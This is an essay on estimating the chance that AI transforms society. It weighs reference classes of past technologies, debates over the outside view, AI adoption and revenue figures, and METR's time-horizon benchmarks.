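The three computing examples come from Makrehchi (2025), who places AI at the end of a fifty-year series of computing revolutions. All three technologies spread widely, but few people would rank any of them with the industrial revolution.

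Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, suggests that AI may join steam, electricity and information technology as a general-purpose technology, and expects its full effect to take time. Steam clearly transformed society. Whether electricity did so on the same scale is a matter of opinion, and that judgment alone changes the share of general-purpose technologies that count as transformative from 37.5% to 62.5%. Both figures overstate AI's chances, because a technology counts as general-purpose only once it has spread through most of the economy.

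In Hanson's list of changes in the growth rate, as Yudkowsky reports it in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters every 230,000 years, and that of farmers every 860 years. The industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Each new mode of growth was therefore between 57 and 267 times as fast as the one before. Another step of that size would reduce the doubling time to between three and 14 weeks. Four cases are too few to support such a precise estimate. Yudkowsky gives Hanson's own extrapolation as one to two weeks, and elsewhere objects to a forecast of between a month and a year.

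They are also a poor guide to when the next change will come, because the estimate depends on whether we count centuries or doublings of the economy. Industry is the only new mode in the 67 centuries since Hanson's date for the start of farming, which suggests a chance of about 1.5% per century. But hunting lasted for about nine doublings and farming for seven or eight, and the industrial economy has already doubled between five and 20 times, so the next change could be due now by that measure.

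*The impact of artificial intelligence* (Garfinkel, 2023) makes the comparison depend on what AI turns out to do. General-purpose technologies usually transform economies gradually and unevenly, but if AI replaces human labour in most fields, the closest precedents would be the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. Makrehchi compares AI's risks with those of nuclear technology and its economic effects with those of the Industrial Revolution.

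This suggests using each group of past cases to answer a different question. The broad class of technologies heralded as transformative is the best guide to whether AI will transform society, because it is the only group that includes many failures. General-purpose technologies can show how long a successful technology takes to have that effect. Past changes in the growth rate can show how large the effect might be if AI replaces most labour, but using them to estimate the chance of transformation assumes that it will happen.

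### The dispute over method

Yudkowsky doubts that comparisons like these deserve the trust given to the outside view, which predicts a case from how similar past cases turned out. That trust comes partly from experiments on everyday planning. In one, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which is also when they said they had usually finished in the past. Yudkowsky compares predicting a student's next essay to drawing another ball from a familiar barrel, because there are many similar cases produced in much the same way. There is no such set of past cases for self-improving AI.

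Yudkowsky calls arguments over which past cases to use "reference class tennis". A LessWrong user called taw grouped the expectation of a technological singularity with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which supposedly have a success rate of 0%. Hanson grouped the singularity with past changes in the growth rate. Yudkowsky says that if he had to pick comparisons, he would choose the origin of life and the point at which human design began to replace evolution. Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that AI was like the cases they chose.

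Yudkowsky's main complaint is that people say "outside view" to end a conversation, as if anyone who still wanted to discuss how AI works were showing off. Hanson replied in the comments that this was unfair, since he had discussed Yudkowsky's arguments at length. He thought it was more important to ask how well grounded each side's concepts were, and what record people had of using ideas like "self-improving" successfully. In a passage quoted in Muehlhauser's *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013), Hanson prefers categories that "a substantial intellectual community" has found useful for related problems.

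By that standard, general-purpose technologies are a better reference class for AI than beliefs in a new world, because economists have long used the category to study growth. But a category can help explain past growth and still be no use for forecasting.

Yudkowsky would rather reason about causes and settle for vague conclusions, such as that some AI will eventually improve itself very quickly. Modesty about a new phenomenon is reasonable, but vague conclusions are hard to prove wrong and can't be used to work out how much to discount claims about AI. A comment in the discussion of *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* (2009) argues the opposite, that even a fairly bad reference class is far more reliable than the best inside view anyone can realistically expect. The experiments support this for essays and Christmas shopping, but nobody has run the comparison for technologies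 that might transform society.

*You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class* (2025) argues that ordinary base rates stop working once AI can draft a paper or prove a lemma in an afternoon. A forecaster can use those abilities to update a prior, but still needs a prior to update. Even people who reject every reference class start from some probability. The best argument for naming a class is that others can then check the cases in it and object to them.

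Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, proposed in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that people stop using the term "outside view". From memories of hundreds of conversations, he listed things people called an outside view, including extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, and dismissing an idea because it sounded like science fiction. One well-known model of AI timelines appeared on both this list and his list of things people called an inside view. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class, and complained that the shared name gave the other methods the good reputation of reference classes.

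Kokotajlo still approves of reference classes, but he wants people to name the method they are using and to call a comparison an analogy if it has few cases or only loose similarities. By that definition, four of the five classes in the table are analogies. One reviewer of his post objected that banning a term is excessive when people could ask "what do you mean?" instead. Kokotajlo agreed that this milder advice was sensible but stood by his own. The milder advice is enough here. Someone who says the outside view counts against transformative AI should be able to list and count the cases.

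### Different views of history

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) suggests why people choose such different cases. It divides participants in the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who don't, and argues that the two camps disagree much more about the history of technology than about AI itself. Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, while weaker ones think it is probable. Some skeptics accept long-range forecasting but predict a different course, and others think that nobody can usefully forecast technology that far ahead.

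Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expects humans and AI to merge in the 2040s, took much of his historical data from Theodore Modis's research, but the two disagree about what it shows. Kurzweil sees exponential growth, produced by a succession of technologies that each level off and give way to a faster one. Modis sees the middle of a single S-curve that will flatten out. More data from the same period might not settle the dispute, because the first half of an S-curve looks much like an exponential.

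Fisher and Severini identify three questions that every forecast of AI's effects has to answer: whether intelligence can exist outside biology and we would recognise it, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and whether innovation will speed up, stay steady or stagnate. They consider the answers beyond scientific proof. That may be true in general, but we can check specific forecasts that people have based on their answers. The historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output and expected technological progress to become almost vertical by 2025. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%, but it has reached about 92% in the US. These failures are a reason to distrust precise dates and ceilings, whether the forecaster expects progress to accelerate or level off.

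They also argue that transformationalists have a lot to prove, since they must show that non-biological intelligence is possible, that history will keep following its old pattern, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. This overstates what they must show, because AI that could do most human work might transform the economy even if other technologies advanced at a steady pace. The best evidence offered for stagnation is an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years. So far, societies have compensated by employing more researchers. If AI can do research, progress could speed up despite this decline, provided that the supply of AI researchers doubles in less than 13 years.

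### Combining several classes

A forecaster who can't settle on one class could narrow it until every case closely resembles AI. They could start with all heralded technologies and keep only those with uses across the economy, then only those that do mental work, and then only those that help to invent their successors. Each step leaves fewer cases that are more like AI. Computers might remain after all three steps, but a single case gives almost no information about a rate, and one more condition would exclude it too.

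The alternative is to use several reference classes at once. Muehlhauser recommends weighting them by relevance, then adjusting the result for anything important they miss. In his example, a diner chooses a restaurant using online reviews, a friend's opinion and their own taste for Asian food. If the diner has just eaten a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for an hour, they need to adjust for that, because none of those sources reflects it. Muehlhauser also suggests saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that there are others.

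In *Combining forecasts*, the statistician Jacob Steinhardt gives a formula for the weights:

weight = 1 ÷ (d² + p(1 − p) ÷ (n − 1)).

Here p is the success rate in the class, n is the number of cases, and d is the forecaster's guess at how far the class's true rate is likely to be from the right probability for the new case. A class gets a low weight if it is a poor match for the new case or has few cases.

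Steinhardt used the formula to predict whether a memoir called *Will* would stay among Amazon's three best-selling nonfiction books for another week. Five of 15 books in the top three had stayed there. He thought books with a history closer to that of *Will* were a better match, but there were only two, one of which had stayed, and the formula gave them about a tenth of the weight of the 15. His four classes together gave 34%, which he raised to 36% because two of them overlapped. A colleague then noticed that autobiographies tend to stay in the top three, gave a probability well above 50%, and was right. Finding a more informative class helped much more than refining the weights.

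Suppose that two of 14 heralded technologies and one of three general-purpose technologies transformed society. A forecaster who thinks AI is much more like the general-purpose technologies might set d at 0.1 for them and 0.2 for the heralded ones. The general-purpose class would still get only 41% as much weight as the heralded class, and the combined estimate would be 20%. The formula fails for a class with no successes or no failures, because p(1 − p) is then zero and three cases look as informative as thousands. Adding half a success and half a failure to the counts first avoids this.

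Forecasters also disagree about how to average the rates from different reference classes. Suppose someone takes a rate of 5% from all heralded technologies, 14% from potentially transformative inventions and 60% from general-purpose technologies. The plain average is 26%. Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which here is the cube root of 0.053 × 0.163 × 1.5, or 0.234, equivalent to a probability of 19%. A claimed probability of 90% is therefore discounted by 71% with the plain average and 79% with the geometric mean.

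*Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts who give an event a 10% and a 1% chance. The plain average is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%. If one expert is right, and each is equally likely to be, 5.5% is correct. The geometric mean makes more sense if both experts are estimating the same thing imperfectly from different evidence.

The plain average, with suitable weights, is usually better than the geometric mean for choosing among reference classes. The main uncertainty is about what kind of technology AI is, and each class gives a probability assuming AI is of that kind. The geometric mean also gives an extreme class too much influence. If the lowest of the three rates were 0.1% instead of 5%, the plain average would fall only from 26% to 25%, but the geometric mean would fall from 19% to 6%.

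Both methods still require judgment about how to weight the classes. Weighting the three original rates 50%, 30% and 20% lowers the plain average to 19%, so the weights can matter as much as the type of average. The classes also overlap. Steam is an invention, a general-purpose technology and the start of a change in the growth rate, so a forecaster who averages the three classes as if they were separate counts it three times.

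### Using the same evidence twice

Someone might start from a rate of 14%, notice how quickly people have adopted AI, and conclude that AI belongs with the general-purpose technologies, whose rate is 60%. That change multiplies the odds by 9.2, so it is justified only if rapid adoption and any other reasons for the change together have a likelihood ratio of about nine.

Adoption can't then be used again to raise the 60%. Every general-purpose technology was widely adopted, including any that fell short of an industrial revolution, so adoption has a likelihood ratio of about one within the new class. If a forecaster counts it again with a ratio of 3, the probability rises to 82%, and the discount on a 90% claim shrinks from 33% to 9%. If the forecaster instead keeps the 14% as the prior, adoption with a ratio of 3 raises the probability to 33%.

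Sceptics can make the same mistake in reverse. If they class AI with overhyped technologies because of its extravagant publicity, and then lower their estimate further because of that publicity, they count it twice. One safeguard is to list the reasons for choosing a class before looking at the rest of the evidence. Those reasons have already affected the prior, so they shouldn't be used to adjust it again.

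### How to test a class

A LessWrong user complained in *By what metric do you judge a reference class* that people can almost always pick a class that gives the result they want, and offered $100 for a solution. There may be no solution for a single event, but Roth and Tolbert show that the problem is easier when people make many predictions. If two models often disagree, a forecaster can collect the cases on which they differ and see what happened. The models can't both be right about the average outcome in those cases, so enough data will show that at least one is wrong.

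The same test could work for technologies. For ten technologies that looked general-purpose in their early years, one reference class might imply a 14% chance that each would transform society, and another a 60% chance. If five of the ten did, that result would be about 31 times as likely under the 60% rate as under the 14% rate. If only two did, that result would be about 25 times as likely under the 14% rate. Ten cases would be enough to choose between rates that far apart.

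Finding a fair set of ten would be harder, because the researcher would have to select them using only what people knew at the time and include technologies like nanotechnology that seemed to have uses everywhere and then disappointed. Davidson's proposal to score predictions made between about 1850 and 1920 could supply some of them. The test can't be run on changes in the growth rate of the world economy, because Hanson's list has only four.

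## What AI's usage and revenue add to the base rate

After taking a prior from a reference class, a forecaster can update on what AI has done so far. People who favour a small discount often point to AI's users and revenue. Having many users and high revenue counts in AI's favour only if, at the same age, past successes had them more often than past failures did.

### How many people and companies use AI

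The share of Americans aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI (programs such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code) rose from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026). This counts anyone who says they use it, at work or elsewhere. The same economists and a colleague report in the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) that the share of workers using it for their jobs rose from 33% in August 2024 to 45% in May 2026. Use is lower in the EU, where 32.7% of people aged 16 to 74 used generative AI in 2025, according to a Eurostat figure cited in *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (2026).

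A smaller share of companies than of workers say they use AI. The US Census Bureau asks businesses with employees whether they used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. In the survey covering September 21 to October 4, 2026, 24.6% said yes, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports a recent average of 40.7% among companies with at least 250 employees.

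The Bureau's older figures are much lower, partly because it used to ask only about AI in producing goods or services. Only 10% of businesses used AI by that definition in October 2025. A chart that joins the two series would show adoption rising about seven percentage points in a month, mostly because the question changed. The wording changed again on October 19, 2026, when the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" because of a presidential order.

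A higher figure comes from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. According to *AI adoption in 2026*, by the investor Benaich (2026), 55.9% of the businesses in Ramp's sample paid for an AI product in September 2026. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) presents this as more than half of "all businesses", but the sample contains only Ramp's customers, so the Census figure is the better estimate for the whole economy.

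### Earlier technologies at the same age

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming) compares the spread of generative AI with that of personal computers and the internet, counting from each technology's first mass-market product. In the latest version, published in Management Science in 2026, AI spread faster at work than the PC did, and it led both the PC and the internet by a wider margin in overall use. An earlier version found that workplace adoption was only about as fast as the PC's. Nearly 40% of adults had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, while the internet had reached 20% after two years and the PC 20% after three (Harvard Gazette, 2024).

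AI's lead depends on when the count starts. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) counts from each technology's first usable product. For AI, it treats that as GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in February 2019. The table gives the paper's figures for the share of US workers using each technology for work, then repeats the PC and AI figures with the count starting at the IBM PC and ChatGPT instead.

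| Technology | Start of the count | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | First mass-market PCs, 1977 | 25% after 7 years | 46% after 16 years |
| Personal computer | IBM PC, 1981 | 25% after 3 years | 46% after 12 years |
| Internet | Commercial opening, 1995 | 16% after 2 years | 42% after 6 years |
| Generative AI | GPT-2, 2019 | 33% after 5 years | 45% after 7 years |
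| Generative AI | ChatGPT, 2022 | 33% after under 2 years | 45% after 3½ years |

AI has spread about as fast as the internet and much faster than the PC if we count from GPT-2, and faster than both if we count from ChatGPT. ChatGPT seems the fairer starting point because GPT-2 was never a product for the general public. Electricity spread more slowly than any of them. Eight years after the power line from Niagara opened in 1896, electric motors supplied a tenth of factory power.

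All these technologies succeeded, and so did the ones AI is compared with in two other publications. The University of Ljubljana's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Has Surpassed Smartphones and the Internet* (2025) reports that generative AI has spread faster than television, mobile phones and smartphones did. According to Verasight's *Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and cell phones*, AI has spread about twice as fast as television did in the 1950s and four times as fast as cell phones did in the 1990s.

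None of these comparisons includes home 3D printers, virtual reality or blockchain. A forecaster therefore knows that AI is keeping up with the successes, but not how many failures also kept up at the same age. We can set rough limits on how well the first two did. Most homes never had a 3D printer, and virtual reality was earning only about $17 billion a year when Vinsel and Funk wrote in 2022. Blockchain is harder to compare, because many people bought digital tokens only to bet on the price.

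A disappointing technology would also spread faster today than in 1984. *2025 Survey of Product Impact in the Connected Economy* (Wagener, 2025), written for a technology trade association, observes that each general-purpose technology has spread faster than the one before. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) says AI has spread quickly partly because it runs on digital infrastructure that people already have and needs no specialized training. The Decoder, covering the first adoption survey, pointed out that PCs and early internet connections cost far more to try.

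For this reason, ChatGPT's first few days are weak evidence. It gained a million users in five days, according to the economist Storm in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI*, but a free novelty could do that and be forgotten within months. It is much harder to explain by curiosity why 800 million people were using it every week in October 2025, almost three years later.

### How much people use it

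Someone who opens a chatbot a few times a year counts as a user in many surveys. In the third quarter of 2026, Gallup found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, while most report no change in mental effort. Another study involving Gallup put weekly use at 28% (Chalfant, 2026, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*).

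Estimates of AI use among the general public vary. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) reports that nearly 90% of generative AI users use it every week but only a quarter use it every day. If 62% of adults use generative AI, about 16% of adults use it daily. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about a quarter of all adults use chatbots daily and about half never use them.

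Most workers also use AI for only part of their jobs. Bick, Blandin, Deming and their colleague asked nearly 14,000 workers which of their ten most important tasks they did with AI, and described adoption as "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI for something. But fewer than 3% of tasks were done with AI by more than half of the people who perform them.

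Executives use it lightly too. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives spent an average of only 1.5 hours a week on it. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 US adults and found that 9% of workers accounted for more than half of all the hours that AI saved.

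Light use of AI would be a bad sign if earlier successful technologies had been used heavily at the same age. We can't tell from the historical figures whether they were, because the Census Bureau asked workers in 1984 whether they used a computer at work, and a "yes" could mean anything from ten minutes a week to all day. Light use is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that AI has already changed how people work than against the comparison with PCs.

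It would be more informative to know how light users' use of AI changes over time. People who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do. This suggests that people learn new uses, though the keenest people may simply have started first. Executives whom the Stanford lab's sources surveyed between May and July 2026 were less optimistic. They expected only a net 4% of firms to start using AI over the next three years, and in most countries they expected the use of generative AI to fall.

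### What customers pay

Revenue is better evidence than a count of users, because customers who find a product useless eventually stop paying for it. In October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed to go public. The filing reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, up from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 (Franzen 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). An amended filing on November 2 reported another $17 billion for the third quarter, but growth from one quarter to the next had slowed from about 144% to 47% (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

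OpenAI's figures are less certain. Huxiu's *互联网与AI热潮* (2026), a Chinese commentary comparing AI with the dot-com boom, says OpenAI's 2025 revenue rose 253% to $13.07 billion and its operating loss was $20.9 billion, but gives no source. SiliconANGLE (2026) cites a report that OpenAI was heading for an $8 billion loss in 2025. The two loss figures may measure different things, such as accounting losses and cash spent.

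When Vinsel and Funk compared AI with virtual reality, each earned about as much in a year as Anthropic alone now earns in three months. The contrast with virtual reality is the clearest evidence available that AI has done better than at least one of the disappointing technologies.

AI's revenue is comparable to that of a large new industry, but it has not caught up with the internet's at a similar age. By Vinsel and Funk's figures, internet software alone was earning $282 billion a year in 2000, five years after the internet opened to commercial use. Bloomberg News' *AI sales start to justify data-center spending boom, report says* (2026) puts worldwide AI sales outside China at $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or $100 billion a year at that rate. The categories don't match exactly, and AI sales have risen since, with Anthropic's quarterly revenue alone growing by about $12 billion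 between the first and third quarters.

### Whether the revenue shows real demand

A company can attract customers by selling computing for less than it costs to provide. Contrary Research's *The Economics of AI Build Out* argued that the leading AI companies were charging too little to recover the cost of developing and running their models. This appears to have been true of OpenAI in 2025. If Huxiu's figures are right, OpenAI would have had to charge 2.6 times as much, without losing any customers, to break even.

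Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, by contrast, was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure, according to the research firm Sacra, and that spending covers more than answering customers' requests. The company made an operating loss of $567 million after $2 billion in charges for matching employees' charitable donations. A price rise of about 3% would have eliminated the loss if no customer had left.

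Headlines reported a much larger loss of $104 billion for the first nine months (CNBC, quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Anthropic S-1*). Most of it was an accounting charge for the rise in value of Anthropic's convertible notes, so it is weak evidence of whether customers pay enough. The falling margin is a better reason for caution. Revenue was 2.08 times computing and infrastructure costs in the second quarter, before Anthropic bought $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. Price cuts and discounts also reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters.

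AI's suppliers may also be funding their own sales. Amazon rents computing power to Anthropic and has committed a further $25 billion of equity to it, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. If Anthropic spends that money on Amazon's data centers, Amazon records revenue that began as its own investment, even if no outside customer has bought anything.

Circular financing of this kind mainly inflates the sales of chip makers and cloud companies. Anthropic's $17 billion comes from companies and individuals paying to use Claude, and doesn't include investments in Anthropic. Some of those customers may be start-ups spending their investors' money, so the figure probably overstates lasting demand somewhat. A forecaster can avoid most of the problem by counting what final customers pay for AI and leaving out what AI companies pay their suppliers.

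### Whether revenue covers the data centers

Warren and Gildea (2026) estimate in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centers now in service. The estimate appeared on November 30, 2026 in Exponential View, whose publisher also sells an investment brief to professionals who follow the AI economy. The publisher therefore has a commercial interest in AI remaining worth following, but no obvious interest in overstating this ratio.

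Some writers contrast AI with past investment busts, in which companies built ahead of paying customers. If they are right, revenue that covers costs would help distinguish a technology from past failures, which tended to lack it. But a technology can last even when its investors lose money. Their examples of busts include the British bicycle makers of the 1890s, whose investors did badly although people kept riding bicycles.

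The 143% also leaves out what companies have promised to build. Warren and Gildea calculate that revenue would have to grow by 64% a year, or 2.7-fold in two years, to cover the data centers committed for that period. Anthropic grew by 47% in a single quarter, far above the required rate of about 13% a quarter, but one company can grow by taking customers from others. Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, or 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate.

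A shortfall would hurt investors and could slow the development of new models. It would be weak evidence that customers had stopped finding AI useful, and the completed data centers would still be available, probably at lower prices.

### Whether customers make money from it

Many companies paying for AI can't yet point to a profit from it. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, the share reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%, even though nearly nine in ten respondents said their organizations regularly used it in at least one business function. As Benaich notes, the profit figure reflects what respondents believe, and nobody has measured what their profits would have been without AI. In *Firm Data on AI*, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years.

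These survey answers make the adoption figures weaker evidence of economic effects. How much they count against AI's future depends again on how earlier technologies did at the same age. Factories took decades to profit fully from electricity, so a similar survey of factory owners in 1904 might well have been discouraging. If successful and disappointing technologies both usually show poor returns at this age, poor returns are only weak evidence against AI, with a likelihood ratio a little below one. The share reporting a profit has stayed flat while adoption has kept rising, which is a somewhat worse sign than a low share alone.

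### What the figures are worth at each level of success

Any likelihood ratio here is a matter of judgment, because the counts for failed technologies are missing. The ranges in the table cover usage and revenue together, since the two overlap too much to multiply as separate evidence. The first prior is The Economist's rough share for wide adoption, the second is invented because no existing count covers productivity, and the third is Freitas-Groff's weighted rate for transformative inventions.

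| Claim | Likelihood ratio | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| People will go on using AI widely | 20 to 100 | 20% | 83% to 96% |
| AI will clearly raise productivity | 2 to 5 | 30% | 46% to 68% |
| AI will cause change on the scale of the industrial revolution | 1 to 2 | 14% | 14% to 25% |

The ratio for wide use is higher than a short historical record could support by itself. If half of all lasting successes had reached AI's present level of use by this age, a ratio of 20 would mean that one failure in 40 had too, and nobody has a list of failures long enough to check that. The better argument is that AI is already in wide use. The claim that it will remain so could prove false only if most users gave it up, and most of them return every week. A claim that AI has a 90% chance of remaining in wide use therefore deserves a discount of 7% at most.

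For claims that AI will raise productivity, the relevant failures are technologies that people use a great deal without producing much more. Social media may be one. Suppose 80% of the technologies that went on to raise productivity had workplace use and business revenue like AI's. The likelihood ratio is 2 if 40% of the failures did too, and 5 if only 16% did. Payments from businesses are a reason to put the ratio nearer 5, while shallow use and the scarcity of reported profits are reasons to put it nearer 2.

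Usage and revenue add least to the case that AI will cause an industrial revolution. People used most of the inventions on Freitas-Groff's list, but the great majority never transformed society, so AI's wide use does little to set it apart. The likelihood ratio may still be somewhat above one, because few of the listed inventions probably spread as fast as AI, and because revenue pays for better models. A ratio of 2 would reduce the discount on a claim made with 90% confidence from 84% to 73%.

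A forecaster who starts from all heralded technologies, including those that failed, should update much more. Suppose that of 100 such technologies, 20 came into wide use and three of those 20 transformed society. Learning that AI is one of the 20 raises its chance of transforming society from 3% to 15%, a likelihood ratio of 5.7. The forecaster who used Freitas-Groff's list began close to 15%. Both would need a different kind of evidence to go much higher.

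## What benchmark trends and measured productivity add to the base rate

Users and revenue show what AI is worth to customers now. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for testing AI systems, may show what AI will be able to do later. Most benchmark scores are hard to relate to the economy, because a model that answers 80% of a set of exam questions could be useful for many jobs or for none. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to solve this problem by measuring the length of the tasks a model can complete, in hours of human work.

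### METR's time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. For most tasks, METR defines the task's length as the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to task length. The model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts that it will succeed half the time.

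The curve is logistic, so each doubling of a task's length divides the odds of success by the same factor. If that factor is two, a model with a two-hour horizon has a 67% chance on a one-hour task and a 33% chance on a four-hour task. Its chance is 80% or higher only on tasks of 30 minutes or less.

The time horizon measures how hard a task is, though people often mistake it for how long a model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

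The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The paper also found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold each year. Two more years at that rate would bring the horizon to about 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

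The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never changed by as much as 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. With an error that large, the true value of a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. METR has also had few long tasks to test with. Only 31 of the 228 tasks that METR (2026) was using in January took eight hours or more. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

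Steady doubling may not mean steady progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that AI models have almost as much trouble with two-minute tasks as with 30-minute ones. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal units the way a thermometer does. If so, the trend can be used to estimate when the horizon will reach 2,700 hours, but not how much more useful a model with that horizon would be.

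AI has also solved problems that nobody designed as a test. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). A month later Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s and an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem. Aaronson described the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

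These are original results in mathematics, so models can do more than repeat what people already know. But software can check a proof, as it can check most of METR's tasks. The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes it easier to train models. It warned that progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

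### Other technologies that improved quickly

Many technologies have improved quickly, both among those that changed society and among those that did not.

| Technology | Improvement | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | From 2,300 on a chip in 1971 to tens of billions, doubling about every two years | Personal computers, the internet and smartphones |
| Solar panels | From about $100 per watt in the mid-1970s to well under $1 | About 1% of the world's electricity in 2015 and 7% in 2024 |
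| Genome sequencing | From about $95 million per genome in 2001 to about $500 in 2022 | Valuable in research and some medical care, but no general transformation of medicine |
| Aircraft speed | From about 30 mph in 1903 to a record of 2,193 mph in 1976 | Airliners fly no faster than they did in 1960 |
| Fusion | The main measure of performance doubled about every two years from the late 1960s to the late 1990s | No commercial electricity |

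The speed of improvement doesn't explain the difference. According to data from the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the cost of DNA sequencing halved about every 14 months, faster than the number of transistors on a chip doubled. Fusion performance improved at roughly the same rate as transistor counts for three decades.

It did matter whether people could use the technology while it was still improving. Each generation of chips was good enough for some new product, and sales of that product helped pay for the next generation. Solar panels powered satellites and remote equipment long before they could compete with coal. A power company has no use for a fusion reactor that consumes more energy than it produces, no matter how much better it is than the last one.

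The effect of a technical improvement also depended on what else had to improve. Reading a genome is only one step in treating a disease. Researchers still have to learn what the genes do, develop a drug and test it on patients, and none of those steps became 180,000 times cheaper. Higher speed made aircraft noisier and more expensive to run, so airlines stopped pursuing it. Flying changed society after that because it became cheaper.

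AI is like transistors in that companies can sell each new generation of models. It may also be like sequencing, if the work that models do badly limits the value of the work they do well. These five technologies are well-known examples and not a fair sample, so the two in five that changed society can't be used as a rate for fast-improving technologies in general. They do show that a steep trend alone is weak evidence that a technology will change society, with a likelihood ratio only a little above one.

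### From benchmarks to real work

Models do worse on work given to them by AI companies' employees than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) studied how the company's researchers use AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours. They were good at monitoring the training of new models, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs finished models. By comparison, a model with a 27-hour horizon, meaning it succeeds at half of 27-hour tasks, should succeed at about 90% of three-hour tasks if each doubling of task length halves the odds of success.

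The gap appears even larger at a higher standard of reliability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the longest tasks that models can complete 80% of the time. Benchmark-based estimates of task length were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios may exaggerate the gap, because employees sometimes assign tasks that nobody could complete as described. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, a model that completed all the others would still succeed only 80% of the time.

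Some of the gap probably comes from work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated the best recent test designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

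A model that can do a task doesn't necessarily save its user time. In early 2025 METR ran a randomized trial in which experienced programmers worked on their own open-source projects, with AI allowed for some tasks and forbidden for others. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the programmers believed AI had made them faster.

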